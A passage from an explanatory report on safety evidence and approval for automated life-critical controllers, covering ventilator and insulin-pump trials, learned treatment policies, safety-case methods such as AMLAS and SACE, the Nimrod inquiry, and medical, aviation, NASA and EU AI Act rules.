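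Trials of this size are even less able to detect rare device failures. Suppose a software fault kills one patient in 500. Among 602 patients, it would cause about one death, alongside about 224 others. Detecting the fault by comparing death rates would take around 900,000 patients in each group. Investigators might instead recognise such a death from the ventilator's records. Even then, by the rule of three, 602 patients without a fatal fault would rule out only rates above one in 200. If those patients averaged four days on the ventilator, that limit equals one fatal fault in about 19,000 hours of use, or one death about every 19 hours across a thousand ventilators running continuously.

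Nobody suggests that the real rate is close to that, but ACTiVE can't rule it out. Ruling it out requires engineering analysis and records of the device in wide use. The trial does support the narrower claim that doctors in well-staffed units can use this ventilator on suitable patients without a large increase in deaths.

### What smaller studies can detect

Before ACTiVE, *Effects of closed loop ventilation on ventilator settings, patient outcomes* (Goossen, Schultz and colleagues, 2024) reviewed 51 randomised trials of six automatic modes and found that the modes chose settings at least as well as intensive-care staff. The trials ranged from 14 to 306 patients, with a median of 60, and only five took place at more than one hospital. The reviewers did not pool the results because the trials differed so much in design.

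Eight of the 51 studies tested INTELLiVENT-ASV, and all eight found no difference in outcomes such as time on the ventilator. ACTiVE later found the same. Five of the eight reported on staff workload, and all five found it fell. Only three reported on safety; two found an improvement and one found no difference. The reviewers say adverse events were seldom reported across the field, so a lack of reported harm is weak evidence that there was none. Automatic modes also differ, and in one trial of another mode, staff had to stop using it in a large share of patients.

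Pilot studies on animals come earlier and test whether a controller works at all. In *SOLVe*, von Platen, Pickerodt and colleagues (2023) tested a new system on three pigs with injured lungs for six hours each. They tilted two of the pigs and briefly disconnected them from the ventilator six times in all, which no ethics committee would allow as a routine test on patients.

According to the abstract, the system met every target more than 75 per cent of the time and avoided critical phases of low oxygen. In the detailed results, however, one pig's saturation fell to 63.4 per cent after a disconnection and stayed below the critical value of 85 per cent for 30 seconds. The controller responded correctly by giving pure oxygen. Two pigs also spent much of the time above the carbon dioxide target. This was partly deliberate, because the designers had ranked protecting the lungs from high pressure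 above removing carbon dioxide, and the controller could exceed the pressure limit only with a clinician's agreement. The pilot showed that the ranking worked as intended, but a clinical trial would be needed to determine whether it is the right one for patients.

The sizes of these studies limit what they could have found. The table's third column assumes the same variation between patients that ACTiVE assumed in its planning, and the last column assumes that staff would have recognised every serious device failure.

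| Study | Subjects on the automatic mode | Difference in ventilator-free days it could reliably detect | Failure rate still possible after a clean run |
|---|---|---|---|
| SOLVe pilot | 3 pigs | None, no comparison group | 63% |
| Median earlier trial | About 30 | 6.5 days | 10% |
| French feasibility study | 100 | None, no comparison group | 3% |
| ACTiVE | 602 | 1.5 days | 0.5% |

In *Effects of Automated Versus Conventional Ventilation on Quality of Oxygenation*, each patient spent three hours on automatic ventilation and three on conventional. Using patients as their own comparison is an efficient way to see which method keeps oxygen closer to its target, but it can't show which one gets people off the ventilator sooner, because every patient received both.

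### Policies learned from patient records

INTELLiVENT-ASV follows rules that people wrote. Other researchers have trained policies on hospital records, hoping to find better settings than doctors choose. In *Development and validation of a reinforcement learning algorithm to dynamically optimize mechanical ventilation in critical care*, Peine, Hallawi and colleagues (2021) trained a policy called VentAI on 11,943 episodes of ventilation. It recommended an oxygen level, a pressure and a breath size for every four hours of a patient's record. They estimated a score of 83.3 for VentAI and 51.1 for the doctors on a measure based on survival.

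No patient had received VentAI's treatment, so the score is an estimate of what would have happened, based on patients whose doctors happened to make similar choices. Few patients' treatment matches a new policy for long. If doctors agreed with the policy on half of their decisions, only one patient in 2¹⁸, or about 262,000, would have received the treatment it recommended for all 18 decisions over three days. There would probably be no such patient among the 11,943 episodes. Researchers then have to combine parts of different patients' treatment or use a model to fill the gaps.

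The records can also mislead because doctors give the most oxygen to the sickest patients, who are also the most likely to die. A policy trained on those records may learn that high oxygen causes death and recommend less of it to the people who need it most. Researchers adjust for how ill each patient was, but a doctor may have acted on something nobody wrote down, such as the patient looking pale or blue. Testing on a second hospital's records doesn't remove the problem if doctors there treat patients the same way.

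*Towards Safe Mechanical Ventilation Treatment Using Deep Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Kondrup, Jiralerspong and colleagues, 2023) used a training method that penalises actions rarely seen in the records. This keeps the policy closer to what doctors have tried, where the estimates are more reliable, but limits how much the policy can improve on doctors' decisions.

ACTiVE, the newest large prospective trial of an automatic ventilator, tested a controller built from rules and formulas, so its results are not evidence about learned policies. They are still a reason for caution about predicted gains in survival, because better ventilation in the patients with data did not produce a detectable gain for the whole group. Learned policies have been used with patients in diabetes care. In *Optimized Glycemic Control of Type 2 Diabetes with Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2023)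 used one to recommend insulin doses for 16 hospital patients under doctors' supervision. Average blood glucose fell from 11.1 to 8.6 millimoles per litre, and no patient had a severe episode of low glucose. However, the study had no comparison group, and finding no severe episodes in 16 patients is compatible with a true rate of 17 per cent.

### Automated insulin delivery

Insulin pumps that adjust themselves are a more mature form of closed-loop control. A sensor under the skin measures glucose every few minutes, and software raises or lowers the flow of insulin. Unlike a ventilator, the pump works at home, often while its user is asleep, with no nurse nearby.

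Trials of these pumps have found clear benefits. *A Randomized Trial of Automated Insulin Delivery in Type 2 Diabetes* (Kudva, Raghinaru and colleagues, 2025) followed 319 people for 13 weeks. The share of time that glucose stayed in the target range rose from 48 to 64 per cent in people given an automatic pump, and from 51 to 52 per cent in the comparison group, who kept their usual way of taking insulin. One person on the pump had a severe episode of low glucose.

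The insulin trial and ACTiVE had different comparison groups and outcomes, so their contrasting results don't show that insulin software is better designed. The insulin trial compared the pump with people managing their own disease around the clock, whereas ACTiVE compared the ventilator with trained staff following a protocol. The insulin trial also measured the quantity that the pump controls. ACTiVE measured ventilator-free days, which depend on infections, sedation, the original illness and many other things that no ventilator can change.

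Wide use has since exposed faults that trials were too small to detect. In 2024, the US Food and Drug Administration announced a recall of a phone app for Tandem's insulin pumps. The app could crash and restart repeatedly, which drained the pump's battery until the pump shut down, even if the dosing software was working perfectly. By mid-April that year, Tandem had received 224 reports of injury and none of death.

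In November 2025, Abbott warned that a problem on one production line could make some of its glucose sensors read too low for long periods. Some automatic insulin pumps use these sensors, and a false low reading can make a pump withhold insulin that its user needs. Abbott had received 736 reports worldwide of serious harm possibly linked to the fault, and seven of death. In the United States, where about three million sensors were affected, there were 57 reports of serious harm and no deaths, or roughly one report for every 50,000 sensors. The 215 people who used the automatic pump in the 2025 trial wore a different make of sensor and would have used about 2,000 of them, replacing each after ten days. If those sensors had a fault that led to reports of serious harm at the same rate, the trial would have had about a 4 per cent chance of recording even one.

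## The safety case and the decision to approve

Someone has to decide whether a cabin agent may control the air that four people breathe. By then the developers may have a hazard analysis, a proof of the switching rule, thousands of simulated missions and a year of trouble-free operation, but none of these is enough by itself. A safety case is a written argument that combines this evidence so that others can follow the reasoning and look for weak points.

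### Claims, arguments, evidence and assumptions

*A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes three parts of a safety case. A claim is a statement that is either true or false, such as "the backup plant starts within 15 minutes". Evidence is what establishes a fact, such as a log of 3,000 test starts. An argument is the rule that links the evidence to the claim, such as "the tests used the same hardware, in the same condition, as the plant on the spacecraft".

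Engineers divide a broad claim into subclaims until each is narrow enough to support with evidence. They also list the assumptions the case relies on, such as "no more than four people will be aboard". Many draw the case as a tree in Goal Structuring Notation, which uses different shapes for claims, evidence and assumptions.

The argument is the easiest part of a safety case to leave out. The 3,000 starts would not support the claim if the testers warmed the filter beds first but the crew will keep them cold. *Safety-Critical Adaptation in Self-Adaptive Systems* (2022) points out that people have reasons for thinking a system safe even without a written case. Writing those reasons down lets an outsider ask whether the beds were cold during the tests.

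### A safety case for the cabin agent

Suppose the top claim is that the agent has at most a one in 1,000 chance of killing its four-person crew over three years. The agent has a separate monitor and a warm backup plant, and a mechanical link keeps each bed's vent shut while its cabin valve is open. Four subclaims support the top claim.

| Subclaim | Evidence | A doubt that would defeat it |
|---|---|---|
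| The team has found the ways the agent could harm the crew | An STPA analysis, outside review, records of failures in earlier life-support trials | The analysis left out a situation, such as a crew member sleeping in a storage area |
| The monitor and backup keep the air safe whatever the agent commands | A proof of the switching rule, 3,000 successful test takeovers | One fault can disable both the agent and the backup |
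| The system detects failed sensors and equipment in time | Fault injection, calibration records, tests of the fixed timetable | Two sensors drift together because they share a calibration gas |
| The crew can take over safely, and the air plant keeps working if they don't | Timed drills that include waking from sleep, tests of the off switch | The crew in the drills knew an alarm was coming |

The second doubt does the most damage. The top claim assumes that the agent fails dangerously about once per mission and that the backup fails in no more than one takeover in 1,000. If one in 100 of the agent's dangerous failures comes from a power fault that also stops the backup, the risk to the crew becomes

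0.01 + 0.99 × 0.001 ≈ 0.011

or 11 times the target. The record of 3,000 takeovers could be perfectly accurate, because the testers ran them all on a healthy power supply.

More takeovers of the same kind would not remove the doubt. By the rule of three, it would take about 3,000 real agent failures to show directly that fewer than one in 1,000 also disables the backup. The team would instead have to trace the wiring, show that the two plants have separate supplies, and test takeovers with the main supply cut. The argument would then depend mainly on the physical separation.

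The four subclaims also leave a gap because they cover only a crew of four. In *Guidance on the Safety Assurance of Autonomous Systems in Complex Environments (SACE)* (2026), Hawkins, Alexander and colleagues at the University of York divide the top claim in two. The developer must argue that the system is safe inside its defined operating context, and that it remains sufficiently safe outside it. If three visitors came aboard, the cabin agent would have to recognise the change, perhaps from faster oxygen use, and switch to a plan that keeps the risk as low as possible, such as running both air plants and banning hard exercise.

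SACE has eight stages, from defining the operating context to verifying the finished system. It covers only development and assumes that somebody has already defined "sufficiently safe". For the cabin, somebody has to justify the figure of one in 1,000 to the people who will bear the risk.

### Integrity levels

A figure like that also determines how carefully engineers must build each part. IEC 61508, a widely used international standard for safety-related control systems, has four safety integrity levels. For a function that runs continuously, the level 1 target is fewer than one dangerous failure in 100,000 hours. The target gets ten times stricter at each level, to fewer than one in 100 million hours at level 4.

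Without a backup, the cabin agent would be allowed to fail dangerously no more than once in about 26 million hours, which is level 3. With the backup, it is allowed to fail once per mission, or once in about 26,000 hours, which is too often for even level 1. Safety then depends on the backup. To meet the level 3 target, a function that works only on demand must fail less than once in 1,000 demands, and the backup is right at that limit.

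Higher levels call for stricter design methods, more thorough testing and more independent review. Completing this work does not measure how often the software fails. DO-178C, an aviation software standard with similar levels, warns that building software to a level does not produce a failure rate that a safety assessment can use the way it uses hardware failure rates. An assessor who sees "level 3" in a safety case therefore learns how the team worked and what failure rate it was aiming for, but not whether the software achieves that rate.

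### Extra evidence for learned components

Because a neural network gets its behaviour from training, the safety case has to cover the training and its data. The York researchers' method for this, *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues, 2021), divides the work into six stages: defining the component's role, setting its safety requirements, managing data, training, verification and deployment. Each stage produces a section of the safety case.

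In one of their examples, a car's vision component must identify pedestrians at a crossing from 50 metres away. To make this requirement testable, engineers specify that the box the network draws around a pedestrian may be at most 10 per cent larger in any dimension than the smallest box that would fit. In the cabin, "never turn off the fan while someone is asleep" might become a limit on how often a network mistakes an occupied bunk for an empty one. The training data would then have to include people of different sizes, lying still, at every temperature the cabin might reach.

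AMLAS covers only the learned component and assumes that the requirements given to it are correct. It is also mainly for networks trained on labelled examples before use. A cabin agent that learns by trial and error has no fixed data set to check.

*Assuring the Safety of Reinforcement Learning Components* (Imrie, Stefanakos and colleagues, 2025) adapted the method to such agents. It replaced the data sets with plans for training, testing and verification, and gave verification to a separate team whose plan the developers could not see. In the paper's example, a simulated delivery vehicle had to reach its goal on at least 60 per cent of missions, spend no more than 20 time steps in unsafe zones and hit an obstacle on no more than 10 per cent of missions. It appeared to meet all three requirements in the developers' 1,000 random trials and in the verifiers' 500. The verifiers then ran 250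 trials that started near the obstacle. The vehicle reached its goal on only 57.6 per cent of these and spent an average of 23.5 steps in unsafe zones, so the researchers advised returning to an earlier stage.

The separate team was clearly useful, but the tests it passed were weaker than they look. The developers measured a success rate of 60.2 per cent in 1,000 trials, with a margin of error of about three percentage points, so the true rate could well have been below 60 per cent. The limit on unsafe zones applied to every mission, but both teams compared it with an average of 15.5 steps, which is compatible with many missions above 20. The paper's formal version of the requirements also swaps the codes for reaching the goal and hitting the obstacle, so read literally it requires a collision on at least 60 per cent of missions. The results suggest that the team ran the check it intended,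 but an assessor would have had to compare the formula with the requirement to notice the error.

Other teams have shown that people can follow AMLAS. *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (2022) applies it to a component that detects pedestrians for emergency braking, a process that produces 34 pieces of safety evidence. *Safety assurance of Machine Learning for autonomous systems* (Paterson, Hawkins and Picardi, 2025) reports uses in healthcare, cars and aerospace. These demonstrations come from developers and users of the method and do not compare products built with AMLAS against products built without it, so they can't show that it reduces accidents.

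UL 4600, an American standard first published in 2020, covers the whole product. It was written mainly for vehicles with no human driver to fall back on. A developer must produce a safety case that addresses each item on long lists of hazards and common mistakes, or explains why the item does not apply. The developer must also choose safety performance indicators, which are measurements that would show whether the case still holds in service, and obtain an independent assessment. The standard sets no pass mark for driving and no required number of test miles, so two products could conform to it and carry different risks. As with AMLAS, there seems to be no published comparison of accident rates.

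Lee and colleagues' 2026 proposal is for generative models and agents built on them. Developers often discover these systems' abilities only after training. Lee and colleagues reviewed 112 studies and produced a classification of claims, arguments and evidence, with four reusable patterns. One pattern is for arguing that a new system is no worse than the one it replaces, and another is for arguing that a system remains acceptably safe after an update.

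Lee and colleagues tried the first pattern on a system that helps officials assess bids for government contracts. In 200 synthetic cases, an AI and a human reviewer were inconsistent 2.8 per cent of the time, compared with 3.0 per cent for two humans. They conclude that officials can safely adopt the system, but the difference is less than half a case in 200, which is too small to support that conclusion. Consistency also does not establish correctness, since two reviewers can make the same mistake. The example shows how to fill in the pattern, but for a system on which no lives depended.

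A cabin team could use the same pattern to argue that its agent is no worse than the space station's conventional controllers. The team would need to compare the two using the same crew size, equipment and faults, and it would need evidence that the conventional controllers were safe enough to serve as a standard.

### Confirmation bias and the Nimrod inquiry

People who write a safety case usually know what conclusion they want. Leveson argued in a 2011 paper on safety cases that this invites confirmation bias, the tendency to look for evidence that supports existing beliefs. She recommended that analysts try to show that a system is unsafe. *How Do Practitioners Perceive Assurance Cases in Safety-Critical Software Systems?* (2018) lists this criticism and others, including that safety cases handle uncertainty badly.

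The best-known example is the loss of a Royal Air Force Nimrod aircraft, which caught fire over Afghanistan on 2 September 2006, shortly after refuelling in the air. All 14 people aboard died. Fuel had probably reached a hot air duct. BAE Systems and the Ministry of Defence had completed a safety case for the aircraft the year before without identifying the danger.

Charles Haddon-Cave, the lawyer who led the official inquiry, reported in 2009 that the people involved had assumed the Nimrod was safe anyway because it had flown for 30 years. Preparing the safety case became a paperwork exercise. BAE Systems handed over its part of the safety case with about 40 per cent of the hazards still open and another 30 per cent unclassified. QinetiQ, an independent adviser, endorsed the work without checking it properly.

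Haddon-Cave recommended keeping safety cases but making them shorter, having people who knew the aircraft write them, and renaming them "risk cases". The dangerous design was decades old, so earlier methods of approval had missed it too. The inquiry is strong evidence that a safety case can give false confidence, but it doesn't show that a checklist of fixed rules would have done better.

Defenders of safety cases reply that independent reviewers can challenge the authors' assumptions. But the Nimrod had an independent adviser only on paper. A reviewer needs enough time and access to examine the case, and the authority to refuse approval. In the delivery-vehicle example, the separate team found problems because it designed its own tests and aimed them at a dangerous situation.

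A team writing a safety case can also search for defeaters, which are specific reasons why a claim might be false or why the evidence might not support it. Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby included this search in their Assurance 2.0 method. The team records each doubt, the steps taken to resolve it and what remains unresolved. For the Nimrod, "fuel could reach a surface hot enough to ignite it" would have been an obvious entry, and 30 years of flying would not have ruled it out. A team could still list only the doubts it knows how to answer, so outsiders should add their own.

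The third reply is to keep testing the case after deployment. *ACCESS* (2024) describes software tools that link a safety case to engineering models and can re-evaluate it using data from the running system, and it uses an underwater vehicle as an example. The cabin's case allows one dangerous agent failure per mission, an average of one third per year. At that rate, the chance of two or more failures in the first year would be about 4 per cent, and of three or more about 0.5 per cent. If two occur in that year, the team should restrict the agent while it investigates, and if a third occurs, it should withdraw the claim. Lee and colleagues warn that continuous updating can overwhelm assessors with data, which is a good reason to choose a few such measures before launch.

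### Approval in medicine, aviation and spaceflight

A safety case is not in itself an approval. In some fields a regulator asks for a safety case, while in others the developer must satisfy rules in a different form.

| Setting | Binding | Not binding |
|---|---|---|
| US medical devices | Federal law and regulations on clearance and approval | Official recommendations on closed-loop devices and planned changes to AI |
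| Airliners | Airworthiness rules on system failures | Roadmaps, concept papers and proposals on machine learning |
| NASA crewed spacecraft | The agency's requirements for its own programmes | Handbooks and technical briefs |

In the United States, the maker of an automatic ventilator generally needs clearance or approval from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) before selling it. FDA's *Technical Considerations for Medical Devices with Physiologic Closed-Loop Control Technology* (2023) contains recommendations on design, laboratory testing, animal studies and labelling. The recommendations are final but not binding, and FDA allows other approaches that satisfy the law. Lenz explains in *Keeping the Patient in the Loop* that closed-loop devices get special attention because the patient becomes part of the control loop and clinicians may be less involved in responding to changes. FDA has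 also asked makers of infusion pumps to submit safety cases.

Aviation rules require that no single failure cause a catastrophe on an airliner and that any catastrophic failure be extremely improbable, which the guidance on meeting those rules puts at one in a billion flight hours. Alves and colleagues describe the usual route to approval as a prescribed verification process for predictable systems. According to Collins Aerospace, learned components are difficult to certify because certification assumes engineers can completely specify and verify correct behaviour before operation. The company and its partners demonstrated a way round this, using a runtime monitor, on a Boeing system for taxiing aircraft. When they gave the learned component a simulated defect, the monitor intervened to keep the aircraft safe.

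Aviation regulators have begun to publish documents on machine learning. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) published a roadmap in 2024 that distinguishes systems that have finished learning from those that continue to learn in service. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency issued a concept paper the same year on AI that assists people or works with them, and proposed detailed specifications in November 2025. Developers can learn from these documents what regulators are thinking, but the documents do not replace the existing airworthiness rules.

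NASA sets the requirements for its own crewed programmes and certifies the result. Its human-rating requirements, NPR 8705.2C, generally call for a system that can tolerate at least one failure without a catastrophe. Functions whose loss would be catastrophic must be able to work without help from Earth. The crew must also be able to override automation, except where switching to manual control would cause a catastrophe. The mechanical link on the cabin vents fits that exception.

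NASA's software requirements, NPR 7150.2D, fit neural networks less well. Tests of safety-critical code must exercise every decision and show that each condition can change the outcome. The tiny network from the earlier proof calculates a removal rate using two terms that switch on at 2 and 2.5 mmHg. Tests at 1.8 and 3 mmHg would exercise each term both off and on, which gives full coverage without checking the removal rate at any pressure in between. The weights determine nearly all of a large network's behaviour, and this kind of coverage does not examine them.

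A private spacecraft outside a NASA programme faces fewer rules. FAA regulations require the operator to provide air that keeps people alive and conscious, but in 2024 Congress extended a limit on new rules for occupant safety until January 2028. Before flying, passengers sign a statement that they understand the risks.

### The EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act adds duties to existing product law. It classes an AI system as high-risk if the system is a product, or a safety component of a product, that falls under one of the safety laws listed in the Act and must be assessed by an outside body. The listed laws include the EU's medical device rules, which put closed-loop treatment systems in their highest risk class. The Act also classes AI as high-risk when it is a safety component in critical infrastructure, such as water or electricity supply. Providers of high-risk systems must manage risks,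 control the quality of their data, keep logs and design for human oversight.

These duties do not apply yet. The National Law Review reported in July 2026, in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, that amendments had moved them to 2 December 2027 for uses such as critical infrastructure and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. Separate aviation law covers aircraft, and the EU is to adapt that law to the Act. The Act's list of products does not include spacecraft.

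The Act's definition of AI excludes software that only carries out rules written by people, so it might not cover a ventilator controller built from such rules, like the one in the ACTiVE trial. It would cover a controller trained on patient records. Both controllers would still need approval as medical devices.

### When a change reopens approval

Approval applies to a particular version of a system. Under US regulations, a device maker generally needs a new submission for a change that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness. McDermott+'s *FDA Issues Final Guidance on PCCPs for AI-Enabled Devices* describes an alternative for AI devices, in which the maker submits a predetermined change control plan with the original application. Vecchione's *FDA issues guidance on predetermined change control plan* explains that the plan covers the intended changes, how the maker will develop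 and test them, and their possible effects. FDA's current recommendations are in *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025).

Once the agency has accepted a plan, the maker can carry out the changes it covers without a new application. Brown and Szewczyk (2025), in *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices*, note that other changes can still require one. For example, a ventilator maker might plan to retrain the software that recognises unreliable oxygen readings, with a minimum accuracy that every version must reach. This plan would not let the maker start selling an adult ventilator for newborn babies. Similarly, the EU AI Act requires a new assessment after a substantial modification, but changes that the provider set out in the original assessment do not count as substantial.

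A safety case links each piece of evidence to the claims that depend on it, which helps engineers see which claims a change affects. The cabin's separate monitor and backup also limit the damage a change could cause.

| Change | Evidence that still stands | Evidence the team must renew |
|---|---|---|
| A new version of the agent's language model | Tests and proofs of the monitor, backup and mechanical link | The agent's failure rate, its response to faults, crew drills |
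| A sensor that can read 0.5 mmHg low, instead of 0.3 | The agent's planning tests, the backup's start-up time | The monitor's threshold, which falls from 2.5 to 2.3 mmHg with a warm backup |
| A crew of seven | The proof that the switch obeys its threshold | The hazard analysis, the threshold, the backup's capacity and most of the tests |

The first row holds only if the new model cannot alter the monitor or use up the backup's power, and if the team knows the model has changed. Lee and colleagues point out that the owner of an AI system often relies on a model from another company, which may update it without notice. A cabin agent should therefore run a fixed copy stored aboard and install a new one only after the people responsible for the safety case approve it.

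Refusing every update would be unsafe too, because some updates fix known faults. On the way to Mars, the crew could run the new version in shadow mode while the old one keeps control, then switch control to the new version when everyone is awake and the backup is ready to take over. If the fault makes the old version too dangerous to leave in control, the backup can run the air plant while engineers on Earth check the update.
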